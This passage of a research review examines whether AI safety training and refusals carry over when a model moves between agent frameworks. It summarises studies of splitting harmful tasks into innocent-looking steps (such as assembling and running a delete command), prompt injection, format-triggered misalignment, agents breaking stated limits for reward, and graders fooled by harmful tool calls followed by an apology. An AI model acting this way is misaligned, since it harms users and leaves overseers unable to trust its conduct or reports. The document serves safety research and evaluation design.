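Safety training alone sometimes holds up well inside an agent framework. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic built a simulated social network and told models to run campaigns to discourage voting or inflame social divisions. A version of the model with reduced safety training completed 59.5% of the steps in the first scenario and 42.1% in the second. The normal version completed almost none, because it generally refused at the start. Comparing the two versions shows that the normal one scored low because it refused, not because it lacked the ability, which most comparisons of frameworks can't establish.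 The requests were blatant, though, and a model may refuse less reliably when the harm is spread over many ordinary-looking steps.

Models may also behave differently in real use than in all of these tests, since they can often recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic estimated from experiments on Opus 4.6's internal activations that this awareness makes the model modestly less likely to cooperate with misuse, so refusals may be somewhat less frequent in real use.

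Anthropic examined conversations from claude.ai and its app that users had rated or that its filters had flagged. In these, Opus 4.6 seemed less likely than Opus 4.5 to be talked out of its ethical limits over a long conversation. But Anthropic found no improvement when it had both models write the next reply in conversations where an older Claude model had given in. This second method is also hard to apply to agents. If the new model calls a tool earlier than the old one did, there is often no comparable reply to score, so a change in how readily a model uses tools can bias the result.

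## Task skills trained in one framework and tested in another

In most comparisons of frameworks so far, researchers ran a released model in several frameworks, usually without knowing which ones its developer had used to train it. If the model refuses less in one framework, its safety training may not have carried over, or that framework may weaken refusals in any model. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train copies of a model in different frameworks and test every copy in all of them. Lyu and colleagues did this with chat templates to study refusals, but few studies have done it with whole frameworks. In 2026, several teams did so for task skills, such as fixing software bugs, and their results show how much of what a model learns in one framework it can still use in another.

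### Two frameworks, crossed

The simplest version comes from Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and with records of a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, fixing real bugs. The stronger model had worked in two frameworks: Mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a few basic tools, and OpenHands, a much fuller coding agent. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen model on about 12,000 successful runs from Mini-SWE-agent and another on about 12,000 from OpenHands. They then tested both copies in both frameworks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports where a fix has to pass the project's own tests. The share of bugs fixed, in percent, was:

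| Trained in | Tested in Mini-SWE-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 |

Each copy did far worse in the framework it hadn't trained in. The original model fixed 22.0% of the bugs in OpenHands before this training. Training it on 12,000 examples of good bug fixing in Mini-SWE-agent made it slightly worse at fixing bugs in OpenHands. The copy trained in OpenHands fixed 28.0% of the bugs in Mini-SWE-agent, but it's unclear whether that is a gain or a loss, because the paper uses the OpenHands baseline for Mini-SWE-agent too.

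Peng and colleagues conclude that the copies had tied their bug-fixing skill to the framework's format for tool calls, the structure of the results it returns, and its conventions for taking turns. A mistake in call format can stop the work immediately, because a framework that can't parse a call can't open the file or run the test. Differences in result structure or turn-taking cause problems more slowly. A model may overlook an error message that appears in an unfamiliar place, or finish the work but not submit it in the way the framework requires.

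The experiment changes all three at once, so it can't show which matters most. Two other open models suggest that call format is only part of the problem. Scale-SWE, which reportedly fixed 64.0% of the bugs in OpenHands, wrote malformed calls in every other framework that Peng and colleagues tried and got no valid score. OpenSWE-32B kept writing valid calls, but its score went from 62.4% in its own framework to 54.9% in Mini-SWE-agent and 3.6% in Kimi-CLI, a coding agent from Moonshot AI. (The paper lists the 62.4% under OpenHands in one table and under SWE-agent in another.)

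Alibaba's Qwen team reported a similar result a few months earlier in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The team trained on runs from six frameworks, including Claude Code, OpenHands and Mini-SWE-agent. More training on one framework's runs steadily improved results in that framework, but the gains carried over poorly to others. The two teams disagree about which direction of transfer works better. Peng and colleagues thought that skills transferred slightly better from the richer OpenHands to the simpler Mini-SWE-agent than the reverse. The Qwen team found that skills transferred poorly from OpenHands to SWE-agent but moderately well from SWE-agent to OpenHands. SWE-agent and Mini-SWE-agent are different programs, so the teams could both be right, but there doesn't seem to be a simple rule about which kind of framework is better to train in.

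### Gains in unfamiliar frameworks

Other experiments found that some skill does carry over. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OPENFORGE RL*, trained the same Qwen model on everyday office tasks such as reading email and updating help-desk tickets. (This is a different team from the ones behind the simulated bank and the retrieval agents.) One copy trained only in ZeroClaw, a light version of the personal assistant OpenClaw. Another did the same tasks spread over ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The share of tasks completed on the first attempt, in percent, was:

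| Trained in | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone added 13.5 points there, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, so roughly a quarter to a third of the gain appeared in frameworks the model had never seen. Training in all three added 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex. These larger numbers are not evidence of transfer, because by then neither framework was new to the model. They show how much the ZeroClaw copy had left to learn. (The second copy's scores are identical to those of the paper's main model, which also trained in a plain ReAct loop, so "three" may really be four.)

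Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built their own frameworks to control what changed. They split a framework into five parts: the system prompt, the tool interface, the form of the tool results, the handling of the conversation history, and the workflow. Each part has three versions, which gives $3^5 = 243$ possible frameworks. The distance between two frameworks is the number of parts in which they differ.

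They trained two Qwen models by reinforcement learning, in some runs using only the basic framework and in others using 18 of the 243. The 18 were balanced so that every pair of versions from two different parts appeared together equally often. The researchers then tested the models in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code. For the larger model, scores on one set of office-style tasks, in percent, were:

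| Trained in | Basic framework | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| Basic framework only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 frameworks | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

In these tests, training in a single framework usually improved performance in new ones. It raised 10 of the 12 scores in Claude Code and slightly lowered the other two, across both models, two training algorithms and three benchmarks.

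Training in 18 frameworks cut the drop between the basic framework and the new combinations from 11.7 points to 1.0, but it cut the drop to Claude Code only from 13.8 points to 10.0. The new combinations rearranged parts the model had already seen in training, whereas Claude Code was built by someone else. Claude Code wasn't especially hard for the model, since the untrained version did slightly better there than in the new combinations. The near-perfect transfer to the new combinations may therefore depend on having trained with every part.

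*Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026; not the HarnessSafe team) trains a model using variants of a single framework. The model attempts each task eight times in DeepSeek's agent framework. If every attempt fails, it tries again in eight edited versions of the framework, each designed to fix a different kind of failure, and learns from those attempts instead. In one case, a model reset a Venmo password with the help of an edited version. After training, it applied the same procedure to reset an Amazon password in the original framework, while a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning requested the reset code but never changed the password. The *Harness-S* model also outperformed the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in Claude Code and OpenClaw, although it did worse in both than in DeepSeek's framework.

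### Why the results differ

The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Peng and colleagues compare a model's score in its training framework with its score elsewhere, while Yu and colleagues compare a trained model with an untrained one in the same framework. By the first method, the ZeroClaw copy also looks like a failure, because it scored 46.0% in ZeroClaw but only 14.7% and 16.8% elsewhere. Without training, however, it would have scored even lower in those other frameworks. The second method shows a loss of 3.0 points in OpenHands and gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points in OpenClaw and Codex, a much smaller conflict than the headline figures suggest. In all three cases, most of the improvement did not carry over from the training framework.

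The starting model and the teacher can't explain the remaining difference, because both teams used the same ones. However, Peng and colleagues used only supervised training for their crossed experiment, while Yu and colleagues added reinforcement learning. When Bai and colleagues compared the two methods by training models in OpenClaw and testing them in Claude Code, supervised training did slightly better. This is evidence against the idea that copying a teacher's runs ties a model to their format while learning from its own attempts does not. For the larger model, supervised training averaged 38.1% over three benchmarks, against 36.3% for reinforcement learning and 32.0% for no extra training. For the smaller model, the figures were 35.1%, 33.4% and 24.5%.

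The amount of training seems a better explanation. Each of the bug-fixing copies learned from about 12,000 runs, whereas the main office-task model had fewer than 900 supervised examples and 343 tasks for reinforcement learning. Heavy training in one format may weaken a model's ability to handle others. Another result in *Orchard* is consistent with this, though it concerns new tasks rather than new frameworks. Reinforcement learning improved a lightly trained model by 6.7 points on bugs in several programming languages, but made a heavily trained one slightly worse at them. Peng and colleagues attribute this to specialization. The explanation is still a guess, because the Qwen team, which varied the amount of training and tested across frameworks, reports only that skills transferred weakly, not that more training made a model worse in other frameworks.

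The difference between two frameworks must affect how well skills transfer between them to some extent, but it's hard to judge from the outside. ZeroClaw is related to OpenClaw, yet training in ZeroClaw helped slightly more in Codex than in OpenClaw. Counting the parts that differ works for frameworks built from interchangeable parts, but commercial products are harder to divide this way.

### How much variety helps

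Developers have concluded that they should train models in more than one framework. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another language model, warns that training in a single framework may tie a model's strategies to that framework's details. The model's developers built many small frameworks with interchangeable parts, because the parts of a product depend on each other and are difficult to vary separately.

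Even a little variety in the training data may be enough for frameworks that the developer knows about in advance. Only 11% of the runs in the full *Orchard* training set came from OpenHands and the rest came from Mini-SWE-agent, yet the resulting model fixed 62.1% of bugs in OpenHands and 64.3% in Mini-SWE-agent. It fixed 45.0% in Kimi-CLI, which was not in the training set. This is far better than OpenSWE-32B's 3.6%, but the two models also differ in starting point, teachers and amount of data.

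Training on more frameworks doesn't always give better results. Bai and colleagues got worse results from training on all 243 of their frameworks than on the balanced 18 with the same training budget, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test. Training on three well-chosen frameworks also gave slightly better results on the new combinations than training on 18 random ones, at least for the office-style tasks.

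Training in a second framework can also lower performance in the original one. When Zhang and colleagues moved half of a small model's training from DeepSeek's framework to Claude Code, the share of app-based tasks it solved in DeepSeek's framework fell from 60.3% to 57.6%, while the share of software tasks it solved there rose by about one percentage point. A small loss isn't surprising, since the model had half as much training in the framework used for the test.

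### From task skill to refusals

Refusals might transfer between frameworks more easily than task skills do. A refusal needs no tool call, only a few sentences of ordinary language, which any framework will accept, so a model can't fail to refuse in the way that Scale-SWE failed to fix bugs. If a model writes a malformed call for a harmful task, nothing happens, but this is because the model was unable to do the task, not because it refused.

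A model can also refuse in its first step, before errors can accumulate, while the bug-fixing runs in *Orchard* averaged 47.5 turns. If a task needs 47 correct steps in a row and the chance of getting each one right falls from 99% to 97%, the chance of finishing falls from 62% to 24%. Real steps aren't independent and agents can correct mistakes, but the calculation shows how slight unfamiliarity with a framework could produce losses as large as those in the crossed experiment.

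But it can only do so if the harm is apparent at the start. When a task looks harmless until halfway through, the model has to decline at every later step where it could do damage, and the chance that it declines at all of them falls as the number of those steps grows.

The model also has to recognize when a situation calls for refusal, and frameworks can change the evidence it has for this. In one version of Bai and colleagues' tool interface, the tools have opaque names, which removes most clues to what they do. One version of the system prompt presents the rules as part of a story with roles. A model can learn to complete tasks despite such changes because a wrong call returns an error and it can try again, but it gets no error message when it fails to refuse. Recognition may not be enough either. Rodríguez and colleagues found that when tools were present, models still separated harmful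 from harmless requests internally but needed a stronger signal of harm before they refused.

If task skill carries over to a new framework and refusals don't, the model will complete more harmful tasks there than it did before the training. The training might also weaken refusals directly. Lyu and colleagues found that training on harmless data in one chat format weakened refusals, often most in that same format, so practice at harmless work in 18 frameworks might weaken refusals in all 18. The scores in these studies count completed tasks, so a model with weaker refusals would appear only to have improved.

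## Safety training tested outside the setting where it was done

*Orchard* trained a model to fix bugs in one agent framework and tested it in another. Similar studies of refusals are hard to find. Most refusal studies change something smaller between training and testing, such as the tools, the subject of the tasks or the kind of attack. One moves to a second framework, but it also changes the attack.

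### From written refusals to tool calls

Nawal and colleagues tested seven models that often wrote a refusal but fetched a web page anyway, and they also fine-tuned those models to refuse. The training data paired 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers, and it contained no tool calls. They then gave the models 296 other harmful requests, along with the tool, and counted how often each model still fetched the page.

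The training clearly carried over in three models. Harmful calls fell from 70% to 51% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 85% to 30% in Hermes 3 and from 90% to 28% in Mistral Nemo. These models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests, so they hadn't just stopped using the tool. Results for the other four were unclear because two stopped calling the tool on harmless requests, one repeated broken fragments of tool calls, and one became noticeably less willing to do harmless work. Nawal and colleagues call the study a pilot because they trained each model only once.

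Training reduced harmful calls most in Mistral Nemo, less in Hermes 3 and least in Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier experiment, which pushed activations along the refusal direction, had produced the same order, with reductions of 33 points in Hermes 3 and 6 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but training on written refusals may help most in models that already use some of the same internal mechanisms to write a refusal and to withhold a call.

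### From file tasks to other tools and another framework

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, come closest to testing a change of framework. They studied harmful tasks that a user splits into innocent-looking steps. In one example, the user asks for a function that returns the text of a delete command, then one that returns the name of the root folder, and then tells the agent to combine the two and run the result.

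Their defense, ReDiR, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Before each action, a small trained add-on reads the conversation so far and produces eight vectors, which the model receives along with its normal input. To get examples of safe behavior, the researchers stated the harmful goal outright and collected the model's safe responses. They then trained the add-on to bring out those responses when the goal was spread over several turns. The model could mostly refuse already, and the training got it to do so in longer conversations.

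The training used 55 file-handling tasks in the OpenHands framework. Dai and colleagues tested the result on all 70 file tasks and on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including databases and online shops, all still in OpenHands. They also tested it on AgentDojo, which has a framework of its own. Attack success rates (ASR), in percent, changed as follows:

| Model | File tasks | Eight new domains | AgentDojo |
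|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 75.7 → 2.9 | 59.0 → 6.1 | 20.7 → 13.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 78.6 → 0.0 | 41.0 → 0.0 | 17.1 → 11.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 75.7 → 12.9 | 63.4 → 6.8 | 4.1 → 3.5 |

ReDiR worked about as well with unfamiliar tools as on the file tasks, preventing 89% to 100% of the attacks that had succeeded in the new domains. The agents deliberately ended 86% to 98% of the harmful tasks in these domains before any harm occurred, so an inability to do the tasks doesn't explain the result. ReDiR also caused no refusals on 50 harmless tasks.

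In AgentDojo it prevented only 15% to 37% of successful attacks. That could be the cost of a new framework, but the threat was new as well. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, where the right response is usually to carry on with the user's task, but ReDiR had learned to end a malicious user's task. (Gemma also completed only 28% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before the defense, so its low ASR there may owe something to incapability.)

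MAGE, a rival defense, did much better in AgentDojo. It uses a second model to keep notes on the conversation and check each action before it runs. Dai and colleagues trained it on the same 55 file tasks. In the eight new domains, ASR with MAGE was still 16% to 34%, well above ReDiR's, but in AgentDojo MAGE cut ASR to about 1% for all three models. Safety training on file tasks can evidently carry over to another framework and another threat. But some of MAGE's success probably came from blocking too much, since Qwen's score on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 83.5% to 69.1%.

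Dai and colleagues also found that a model's results on its training situations were a poor predictor of its results elsewhere. Qwen3.5 9B stopped safely in 84% of the training situations whether the example responses came from a larger Qwen model or from DeepSeek V4 Flash. On new tasks, it stopped safely 80% of the time with the larger Qwen model's examples and 67% with DeepSeek's. With its own responses as examples, it stopped safely in 94% of the training situations and 95% of the new ones.

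### Refusal as a tool

Models sometimes refuse in words but act anyway, and one remedy is to make refusal itself an action. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a refusal tool that takes a reason as its argument and ends the run when called. In its method, MOSAIC, the model plans, optionally writes a separate safety check, and then acts or refuses.

They trained four open models by reinforcement learning on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. The model attempted each task four times, and GPT-4o compared the attempts in pairs. The reward for a run $\tau$ was

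$$R(\tau) = r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}},$$

where $r_{\text{align}}$ counts the comparisons the run won (with half a point for a tie), $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards correct syntax and $p_{\text{length}}$ penalizes long turns.

The tests used other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of refusals on AgentHarm and the percentage of instructions hidden in tool results that succeeded on Agent Security Bench, before and after training. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received no training, so for them "after" means that the researchers had added the instructions and the refusal tool.

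| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Hidden instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 40 → 33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 46 → 43 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 28 → 39 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98 → 98 | 34 → 39 | 30 → 18 |
| GPT-4o, no training | 0 → 92 | 0 → 19 | 67 → 27 |
| GPT-5, no training | 0 → 91 | 0 → 24 | 3 → 2 |

Something did carry over to new tasks, but it wasn't always more caution. Phi-4 refused fewer harmful tasks after the training and followed more hidden instructions, while helping with many more harmless tasks. Three of the trained models started far apart and ended close together, refusing 87% to 89% of harmful tasks and 15% to 23% of harmless ones. GPT-4o's instructions as judge were to prefer refusal for harmful tasks and helpful completion in borderline cases. The models may have learned that balance and taken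 it with them to the new benchmarks. (Qwen3 30B, which already refused almost everything harmful, is the exception.)

The results also vary by chance between runs. In six more runs with the same settings, Qwen2.5 refused between 75% and 94% of harmful tasks, compared with 74% for the untrained model.

Agarwal and colleagues changed the tasks, the other tools and the threats, but kept the refusal tool in the tests and report no results for the trained models without it. The GPT results suggest that this omission matters, since adding the tool and its instructions changed the GPT models' behavior more than training changed that of any open model. But the GPT models' refusal rates of zero before the tool was added are a little suspicious. GPT-5 scored only 0.11 out of 1 for harm with no recorded refusals, so it may have been refusing in words that the scoring didn't count, or failing at the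 tasks.

Qwen2.5 refused only 59% of harmful tasks when the researchers trained it with the tool but without the separate safety check. In a framework without the tool, a model trained this way would have to refuse in ordinary text. It may not have practiced that during this training, and nobody seems to have checked whether it would refuse.

Developers could instead transfer safety instructions to a model without changing the model itself. *SafeEvolve* (2026) developed prompts and written skills with Qwen3.5 4B, then gave them to other models without training those models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained only a little protection. One with 8 billion became safer on every benchmark, but sometimes did less useful work while under attack. So safety instructions, too, may transfer poorly from one model to another.

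### Staying within the rules in new kinds of work

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied a different kind of safe behavior: doing a task while respecting a stated limit. Some training tasks capped the number of requests the agent was allowed to make to an outside service. In the tasks designed to create a conflict, Shen verified that some forbidden course of action would earn more reward than any permitted one.

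Shen trained one copy of Qwen3.5 4B on the reward for work alone. Another copy lost one point if it broke a rule at any time during the run:

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - I(\tau),$$

where $I(\tau)$ is 1 if run $\tau$ contains a violation and 0 otherwise. Both copies trained only on tasks about limited resources. Many of the test tasks instead involved preparing a release while the rules changed. For example, the owner might revise a validation rule after a report had passed, so that the old report no longer counted. The share of runs that finished the work without breaking a rule, in percent, was:

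| Test | Untrained | Work reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limits, as in training | 72.9 | 25.0 | 91.7 |
| Changing evidence rules | 67.2 | 53.1 | 89.1 |
| Changing rules and permissions | 42.2 | 45.3 | 56.3 |
| Changing rules, warehouse version | 77.1 | 52.1 | 87.5 |
| Changing rules, finance version | 56.3 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| Changing rules, manufacturing version | 58.3 | 35.4 | 83.3 |
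| Changing rules, public services version | 27.1 | 33.3 | 45.8 |

Shen's main comparison is between the two trained copies, which differ by 36 points on the changing evidence rules. This overstates the penalty's effect, because the copy trained on work alone had learned to break rules. Compared with the untrained model, the gain is 22 points, slightly more than the 19 points on the request limits used in training. In the other new tests, it is between 10 and 27 points. By this stricter measure, roughly the whole gain carried over to new rules, new wording and new tool names.

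In another transfer test, Shen trained a copy with the penalty on software repairs, then gave it new tasks about dividing up resources. The copy broke no rules in 48 test runs on repairs, but it broke a rule in 39 of 62 runs on the new tasks, the same number as the untrained model. The untrained model had hardly broken any rules on the repair tasks, so the copy may have learned little about respecting limits from training on them.

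All these tasks come from the same generator and state their rules explicitly, and the agent stays in the same framework in every test of the penalty. Extending the results to refusals is also an inference, because an agent that learns to get a fresh approval before publishing hasn't necessarily learned to turn down a request for ransomware.

### Safe in the standard test, unsafe in another format

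Some problems survive safety training but don't show up in ordinary tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user can become harmful in general, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad training data with harmless conversations.

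In the standard test, which asks general questions such as how to make a quick buck, this seemed to work. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. GPT-4o's rate rose to 25.0%, and GPT-4.1's rose from at most 2.1% to 43.3%. The questions had nothing to do with programming, so the format alone brought the behavior back, and coding agents routinely work with similar formats.

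A topic can have the same effect. After training on data that was one-fifth poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried correcting a model after the bad training by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. This is closer to ordinary safety training, and it worked much better. Misaligned answers nearly vanished in the standard test and fell to 0.41% with the Python prompt, so the effect of the chat training carried over almost completely to the coding format.

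MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied a case closer to agent frameworks. Their model still misbehaved on agentic tasks after chat-style safety training, and Dubiński and colleagues count this as another example of conditional misalignment. In both studies, earlier training had taught the model the bad behavior, and safety training then had to remove it. This differs from a model that never learned to refuse in a certain framework, so any conclusion about refusals is again an inference.

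Anthropic's interpretability team has a similar impression of the company's models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### A learned reason or a learned cue

Another Anthropic study found that some kinds of safety training transferred well and others poorly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is a different task from acting, this cut the models' own misbehavior to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like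 those in the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits.

There are two competing explanations of what safety training teaches. A model might learn a reason, for example that a request would help someone commit fraud, and apply it wherever it recognizes the same situation. Or it might learn a response to cues that happened to surround harmful requests in training, such as chat markers, a familiar sentence form or the absence of tools. In a single framework, these can look identical. In a new one, they make different predictions:

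| In the new framework | If the model learned a reason | If the model learned a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful request, unfamiliar format | It still refuses | It refuses less |
| Harm hidden across several steps | It refuses once the harm is clear | It may never refuse |
| Harmless request that resembles the refused examples | It helps | It refuses |
| Familiar markers put back | Little changes | Refusals return |

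Kutasov and colleagues' results fit the first explanation when they trained models on why to act well, and the second when they trained them on near-copies of the test. The near-complete transfer from file tasks to databases and shops also suggests that the models learned a reason, since those tasks share few surface details. But all those runs used OpenHands and ended safely through the same "finish" action, so the framework could have been the cue. Performance improved less on AgentDojo, which lacks that cue, but the different threat there could also explain the smaller gain.

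Evidence from refusals partly supports each explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 tends to stop a harmful answer after new assistant-turn tokens, which looks like a response to a cue. The models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested refused less when tools were present but still recognized harm.

This suggests a mixed explanation, in which a model recognizes harm almost anywhere but reliably acts on that knowledge only in familiar settings. If so, safety training for a new framework might be able to concentrate on connecting that knowledge to the actions available there, without teaching the model again what fraud is. ReDiR does roughly this when it brings out responses that the model already gives to a plainly stated request. Whether it would be enough to produce refusals in an unfamiliar framework is still unknown.

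### What varied training favors

If a model has learned a cue, one possible remedy is to train it in many settings, so that no single cue works everywhere. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. Those strategies may include undesirable ones, such as seeking reward, which is the paper's example.

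Extending the prediction to refusals is an inference. If every training framework rewarded a model for declining a harmful task before acting, varied training should favor that habit over one tied to a particular chat template. But if the graders read only the final message, a model could make the harmful tool calls, apologize at the end and earn full reward in every framework. Training in more frameworks would then spread that habit too. What the graders check may therefore matter as much as the number of frameworks.

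Diluting training data with harmless examples also differs from making it more varied. Shen trained copies of a model on different mixtures of tasks with and without a profitable violation. After equal amounts of training, the copy trained with such violations available in a quarter of its tasks committed them in 18.8% of restricted test runs, against 81.3% for the copy trained with them available in every task. With further training, the rate for the one-quarter mixture reached 97.9%, so the ordinary tasks had only slowed the learning. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, harmless data hid a bad habit from the standard test without removing it. Neither study's added data trained the model to behave differently in the situations that caused the problem.

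### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

After safety training, developers usually go on to make a model more useful, and fine-tuning on harmless chat data can weaken refusals. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested whether this also happens with agents. The test used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

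Most requests in ToolEmu are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much larger. Qwen2.5 7B looked up the existing order and guessed a new dose, but after safety training it asked the user for the amount. Asking is often the best response in ToolEmu, so "safety" here includes much more than refusing.

Plaut trained four open models on pairs of better and worse runs, using half of the tasks for training and the other half for testing. Some copies trained for safety ($S$), some for helpfulness ($H$), and some for safety first and helpfulness afterwards ($S,H$). The share of the safety gain that persisted was

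$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}.$$

A value of 0 means that helpfulness training erased the safety gain, and 1 means that it had no effect on safety. The average was 0.84, with individual results from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain, leaving an average of 0.04 to 0.11.

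This result is more hopeful than the one Lyu and colleagues got with harmless math problems. But the two studies used different training methods and definitions of safety, and Plaut can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Across all the training orders, safer models were also generally less helpful, even though the training data included runs that scored well on both safety and helpfulness.

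All the open models Plaut tested had already been through their developers' training, but without further training, none averaged more than about 1.8 out of 3 for safety when scored by one of the evaluators. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of checking. Plaut suggests that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agentic settings. Alternatively, that training may never have covered requests like these, which don't need to be refused but are dangerous because a detail is missing.

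The 84% figure doesn't directly measure the effect of changing frameworks, because both rounds of training and the test took place in ToolEmu. A developer who trained for safety in one framework and for helpfulness in another could get a better or a worse result. If frameworks behave like the chat formats that Lyu and colleagues tested, using the same framework throughout makes this a fairly demanding test. But harmless training in a different framework could weaken refusals in that framework. Tests in the original framework might not show this, just as tests in the chat template alone did not show that plain-format training had weakened refusals in the plain format.

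## How to test whether safety training survives a change of framework

An experiment that changes only the agent framework needs to measure a model's refusal rate before and after safety training, both in the framework used for training and in another. All four measurements should use the same harmful requests, along with a set of harmless ones to detect over-refusal.

### Retained gain

Write $b$ for the refusal rate on harmful requests before safety training and $a$ for the rate after it. The retained gain is

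$$R = \frac{a_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{new}}}{a_{\text{train}} - b_{\text{train}}}.$$

Suppose safety training raises the refusal rate from 40% to 90% in the training framework and from 30% to 55% in another. The gains are 50 and 25 points, so $R = 25/50 = 0.5$, which means half of the improvement carried over.

It is tempting to measure only the trained model and compare 90% with 55%. Those two numbers matter to anyone about to deploy the model, but they fit very different accounts of the training:

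| Training framework | New framework | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 → 90 | 5 → 55 | 1.0 |
| 40 → 90 | 30 → 55 | 0.5 |
| 40 → 90 | 55 → 55 | 0.0 |

In the top row, the training carried over completely, and the new framework lowers refusals by 35 points with or without the training. In the bottom row, the training had no effect in the new framework. A developer would probably change the framework in the first case and the training in the second.

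The ratio becomes unstable when the gain in the training framework is small. If refusals rise from 90% to 94% in the training framework and from 80% to 82% in the new one, $R$ is again 0.5. But with 300 separate requests for each measurement, the four-point gain has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.2 points. The standard error of $R$ is roughly 0.85, against 0.08 in the first example, so the result is consistent with anything from full transfer to a real fall in refusals in the new framework. The ratio can also mislead when the refusal rate in the new framework starts high. A model that already refused 95% of requests there could gain at most five points, which would look like poor transfer. Researchers should always publish both gains, and give the ratio only when the training gain is several times its standard error.

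Outsiders rarely have a model from before its safety training, but they can train an open model themselves, as Peng and colleagues did for bug fixing. They could also give another copy the same amount of ordinary training without any refusals, because any further training can change how a model behaves. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a similar control, comparing models trained on subtly harmful medical advice with models trained on correct advice.

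The other copy would get its safety training in the new framework. If that training raised its refusals there from 30% to 80%, the original copy's 25-point gain would be half of what was possible. If it raised them only to 55%, the original training would have carried over about as well as anyone could expect.

### Adding one layer at a time

A retained gain of 0.5 doesn't show which part of the framework cost the other half. To find out, researchers could move from the training framework to the new one in five steps, and measure the model before and after safety training at each:

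| Step | What changes | What to check in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Turn markers and role tokens | The messages and their order are the same |
| Roles | The label on each piece of text | Only the labels have moved |
| Tool descriptions | The list of functions and the syntax for calls | The request has the same words |
| Wrapper text | The framework's instructions and reminders | No unplanned sentences have appeared |
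| Loop | The software runs tool calls and returns the results | Earlier messages and reasoning are still there at each call |

Until the last step, the software would record tool calls without running them. This keeps the first response comparable across the first four steps and shows whether a model that refuses in words still tries to call a tool.

The log should contain the final token sequence, not just the list of messages. Comparing each step's sequence with the previous one would reveal unplanned changes, such as the date that Llama 3.2's template adds or the reasoning that some frameworks drop between calls. For most closed models, outsiders can log only the messages they send and the input token count the service reports, which is enough to catch some omissions.

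The log also needs to include the temperature and reasoning settings, since a framework may set these itself. Kaplan found that when Qwen3.5 9B reasoned before answering, it gave much the same answers after training on data that was three-quarters harmful as after training on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If reasoning can also mask the effects of safety training, a framework that turns it off could change the retained gain even if none of the five layers caused the change.

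### Layers that interact

Adding layers in a fixed order can put the blame on the wrong one. Suppose safety training gains 50 points in the original framework, 45 with the new tool descriptions alone, 45 with the new wrapper text alone, and 25 with both. If the tools come first, they appear to cost 5 points and the wrapper text 20. In the opposite order, the costs are reversed. The interaction is

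$$I = G_{\text{both}} - G_{\text{tools}} - G_{\text{wrapper}} + G_{\text{neither}} = 25 - 45 - 45 + 50 = -15,$$

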